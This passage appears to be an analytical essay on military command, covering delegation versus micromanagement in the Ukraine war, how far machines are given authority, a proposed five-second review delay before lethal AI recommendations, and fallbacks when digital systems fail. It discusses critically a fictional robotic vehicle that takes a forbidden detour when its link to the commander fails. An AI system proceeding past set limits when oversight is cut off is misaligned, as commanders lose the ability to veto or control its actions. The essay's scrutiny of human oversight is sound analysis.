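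Jamming is a military example of such a dependency. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, describes platoons whose vehicle-mounted jammers can interfere with their own radios and those of the units they support. He writes that when forces do not synchronise their jamming, friendly fire is inevitable and whole operations can fail. Commanders can safely remove the need for coordination, for example by assigning frequencies and sectors in advance. If they instead skip coordination that units still need, they relieve overload briefly but then cause friendly fire or a gap in the line.

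### Russian and Ukrainian command since 2022

The war in Ukraine offers examples of both central and delegated control. In Fortune (2022), the former defence minister Andriy Zagorodnyuk said Ukraine survived the first months partly because its reformed army handed decisions to the lowest possible level. He was minister during the reform period, so he was hardly a neutral judge. Shevko (2025), in *Intelligence officer highlights major command issues in Ukraine’s military strategy*, quotes an officer who also remembered a time when platoon, company and battalion commanders made their own decisions.

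Authority later moved up the chain of command. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Syrskyi's flawed, unfinished corps system key for Ukraine's front-line stability* (2026), brigades answered to temporary headquarters whose commanders kept changing. Often nobody between a brigade and the General Staff was properly responsible for the brigade. Generals, including Oleksandr Syrskyi, then the commander-in-chief, ended up issuing orders about individual positions or platoons.

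Generals still directed platoons, even though Ukraine had excellent software for delegation throughout this period. Its Delta system shows brigades and the General Staff the same picture. *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (2026), a report by the Dutch defence institute HCSS on a visit to Ukraine, says Delta helps lower echelons act on their own. Another program, Kropyva, cut the time needed to target artillery from more than 20 minutes to one.

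Tight control also made the reports it depended on less reliable. Some brigade commanders did not report lost positions because they feared being court-martialled or ordered to retake them with too few infantry. A general directing platoons could then be using an inaccurate map, and a neighbouring brigade could suddenly find Russian soldiers behind it. Nine commanders separately told the Kyiv Independent about systematic false reporting.

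In February 2025 Ukraine announced permanent corps, each commanding several brigades, to fill the gap between brigades and higher headquarters. These corps are the best evidence that more central control can work. In August, after Russian troops broke through near Dobropillia, the headquarters of the 1st Azov Corps took over the sector without most of its own brigades, and Ukrainian forces then cleared the breakthrough. Late in the year the Khartiia Corps put its own troops, other brigades and separate drone units under one commander and retook most of Kupiansk, which dozens of battalions acting alone could hardly have done.

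But these corps grew out of some of Ukraine's largest and best-equipped brigades, so their success may be due more to people and money than to the chain of command. Weaker corps did much worse, and Syrskyi dismissed two of their commanders in September 2025 after Russian advances. HCSS found a shortage of trained staff officers. NATO staffs a corps with colonels and majors, whereas Ukrainian corps often had lieutenants and captains, which led to "centralized and slower decisionmaking". Parfonov (2025), in *Ukraine's Military Transitioning to Corps-Based Command Structure*, adds that many brigades still had superiors with overlapping authority. A former commander of the Azov Brigade called the reform a "hasty pseudo-solution" in the Kyiv Independent's *Nearly a year on, Ukraine army's shift to corps command struggles to deliver*.

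Both approaches failed near Huliaipole. Territorial brigades there repeatedly retreated hastily in late 2025 because they had too few soldiers to make much use of their freedom to decide. Syrskyi sent in assault troops who reported directly to him. According to the Kyiv Independent, defensive lines buckled while those troops were retaking villages.

Russian command is more centralised, partly for political reasons. *Russia's Selective Adaptation*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that the Kremlin sees initiative at lower levels as a threat. The lowest-ranking leader with professional training is a lieutenant, so senior officers have moved close to the front to keep control, and many have died there. Decisions are slow, and subordinates tell superiors what they want to hear.

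Yet central control can work well for narrow tasks. Watling describes Russian command posts that follow groups of two to five soldiers by drone and guide them by radio to hiding places near Ukrainian lines. The soldiers need little training because the command post navigates for them. This method has become better at inflicting casualties, but Watling considers it wasteful because Russia keeps losing infantry before they gain experience. The method also needs a working link to every group. Russian forces relied on illicit Starlink access for front-line communications and drones until SpaceX cut it off in February 2026, according to CSIS's *Russia's Cap on Partner Aid*.

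The more proficient Ukrainian assault units also watch their infantry by drone, but each seven-person section has its own commander, who directs its movements. Control has moved down one echelon from brigade headquarters, because even a company's attack now needs drones, jammers, artillery and ground robots. Ukrainian officers told Watling that units lose about 5% of their force in successful attacks with these methods in good terrain and 10% in bad, but up to 50% in unsuccessful attacks without them. These figures exaggerate what the methods contribute, because they compare successes with failures and come from two commanders who helped to develop the methods.

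This evidence does not isolate the effect of command style, because the units also differ in training, equipment and leadership, but it does count against Wallace's claim that even some micromanagement can be catastrophic. The Russian army has fought for nearly five years under far more micromanagement, inefficiently and with enormous losses, without collapsing. Delegation also takes time to build. Ukraine's chief sergeant, quoted in ArmyInform's *A Commander does not need a detailed order* (2025), argued that circumstances change faster than orders can travel, but that mission command would take time and education to establish.

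Russia plans a battlefield software system to compensate for rigid command and slow decisions, according to a Forbes analysis relayed in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called “Svod”* (2026). Such a system will also process false reports faster if subordinates keep filing them.

### Delegating to a machine

How much authority a machine should have is disputed. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth and colleagues object to "meaningful human control", which they define as direct oversight by a person who can intervene. This control needs a link an enemy can jam, and it gives up much of the machine's speed, so they propose that people set only the intent and the limits.

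In the paper's fictional example, a commander tells a robotic vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital by a concealed route, and to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, learns that the message has not arrived, and takes the detour anyway. The commander finds out partway through the detour and approves it.

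Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is. But when the link failed, a requirement to consult the commander became permission to proceed. This was command by negation, in which a subordinate acts unless the commander objects, except that no veto could get through. If an armed vehicle followed the same rule, an enemy could loosen the limits on it by jamming its link. A commander therefore has to state beforehand which limits still apply when nobody answers, much as a drone crew has to choose what its drone does when the link drops.

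The chapter also relies too heavily on its own story. In 2020 the analyst Robert Bunker answered "Yes and No" when assessing whether machines could meet several principles of mission command. The chapter changes his verdicts on understanding, intent, orders and initiative to a yes, partly qualified, after describing a vehicle that meets them in the story. It still answers "No" for mutual trust and concedes that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined".

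*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) makes a more cautious proposal. Machines would continuously observe and interpret the situation and carry out orders within limits that people set, but a person would still make the decision. This should reduce the use of stale information because the machines would check the situation far more often. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief points out that the human decision still limits speed. If machines cut the other work from ten minutes to ten seconds and the officer's decision takes one minute, the cycle falls from 11 minutes to 70 seconds, but an opponent who removes the officer needs only ten seconds. Murray and colleagues accept this disadvantage because they consider losing accountability for the use of force worse.

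Critics doubt that anyone can write instructions that will work in battle. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* revives an argument that the computer scientist David Parnas made when he resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme. He argued that fire-control software relies on assumptions about enemy weapons, and the enemy can change those weapons on the day of battle. Military software became reliable only because people repaired it in the field. Programmers flew out to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

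Parnas was writing about hand-written rules. Today's AI handles far more situations its makers did not foresee, so his objection is weaker than it was in the 1980s. But an enemy still looks for the cases that training missed, and the first attack of a new kind leaves little time to learn.

Human subordinates misread intent too. Suppose a commander orders a unit to hold a bridge so that a convoy can cross, and the convoy takes another road. A good lieutenant sees that the order has lost its purpose and leaves, or asks to. A machine told only to "hold the bridge" may stay until it is destroyed. If somebody also gave it the purpose, it might work out that it should go, but the commander would need test evidence that it reasons this way. The lieutenant has years of shared training, a personal stake in the result and some idea of what the commander would find unacceptable. The machine, however,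 does not get tired or frightened, and it can apply a limit such as "no firing within 500 metres of the hospital" more consistently.

The lieutenant loses this advantage if nobody explains the commander's aim, and then has as little to go on as a badly instructed machine. RUSI's *The Russians’ kill-chain is improving* quotes a 2022 report that found Russian leaders "culturally averse" to giving the people who carry out orders the context they need to use judgement.

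### A minimum time for review

A law could also require a delay before an attack. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, proposes at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The delay is meant to stop people from approving recommendations they haven't had time to read.

Viteznik's lower bound comes from studies of drivers who take back control from automated cars. They can't form even a minimal picture of the situation in less than about three seconds, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. But a driver only has to grasp a familiar kind of scene and then steer or brake, while an officer may have to work out whether a lorry is a rocket launcher. The upper bound comes from research in which position updates that arrived about ten seconds late made soldiers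 worse at telling friend from foe. That harm came from old data, so it doesn't apply to a reviewer who spends ten seconds on fresh data.

The proposal also cites the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, and says the operator had less than ten seconds to decide. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute, 12 times the proposed minimum of five seconds. Viteznik concedes that five seconds might not have saved the aircraft. The rule also would not have changed the reported reviews in Gaza, where people already spent about 20 seconds on each name.

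A five-second gap between recommendation and approval also doesn't guarantee that an officer considered each target for five seconds. If software recommends 60 targets at once and an officer approves the whole list five seconds later, the officer had an average of a twelfth of a second for each. Even at five seconds per target, one officer could approve 1,000 targets in under an hour and a half.

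The exemptions make sense in principle, because they cover systems that stop incoming rockets, shells and missiles, where a five-second delay could be deadly. Commanders could also waive the rule in other cases. But whether an exemption applies depends on what the crew thinks it is shooting at. The Patriot's software displayed the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the crew of USS Gettysburg mistook two friendly jets for cruise missiles, so both crews would have considered themselves exempt.

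The rule would still stop designers from building a system that fires at people or vehicles the instant it recommends doing so, and it would do little harm when the target isn't urgent. It addresses approvals given too quickly for thought, but not a lack of independent information. It could also delay the response to an exempt threat if the crew fails to recognise it as exempt.

The Cipher Brief article proposes that if reviewers can't really check what a machine recommends, the force should slow the machine down or narrow its task until they can. Otherwise, it should admit that the machine is deciding and design the controls accordingly. The article also describes a Microsoft programme in which engineers in China maintained American government systems while "digital escorts" in the United States entered the changes for them. The escorts often did not understand what they were entering, and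 more time alone would not have given them the skills to check it.

### Preparing for failed systems

Staffs can also prepare for a system to fail. Neads and colleagues describe a British Army exercise in which a crowded network left some units' positions out of date on a new digital map. Officers lost trust in the whole map and tried to confirm every position by radio. Eventually they abandoned the system and went back to paper.

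That fallback worked because the staff still knew how to plot by hand, but it took a lot of radio time. If a headquarters follows 200 units and each radio check takes 30 seconds, the checks occupy one channel for 100 minutes. A display that showed the age of each report might have let the officers check only the doubtful ones.

Visible fault warnings help keep crews from trusting broken equipment, such as the IFF on Gettysburg. A warning that is on most of the time makes the problem worse, because crews learn to ignore it. Armies may also prefer not to find out about weaknesses in their systems. One Australian officer complained to Neads and colleagues that the army avoided rigorous tests of its network security because it feared the results would undermine users' confidence.

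Practice addresses the loss of situation awareness that makes a sudden takeover difficult. Digital systems often fail abruptly, so instructors should not announce a failure during an exercise. They can freeze a drone feed or insert an old track and time how long the staff takes to notice. Exercises also have to include equipment that works, or crews will become averse to using it. Crews may not have enough time to practice; the Gettysburg had only a few days with its strike group.

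A fallback needs its own decision margin. In the example of the rocket launcher beside the wood, the chain of command takes 19 of the 20 minutes available. If the digital map fails and plotting on paper adds two minutes at the battalion and two at the brigade, the order takes 23 minutes and the launcher escapes, even if everybody does the paper drill perfectly. A standing rule that lets the brigade order the strike whenever the map is down would save the four minutes the division takes and bring the total back to 19.

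That rule also removes the division's check that no friendly helicopter is in the rockets' path. The division can replace the check by reserving a strip of airspace for them in advance, but then helicopters have to fly around the strip every day, even when the map works.
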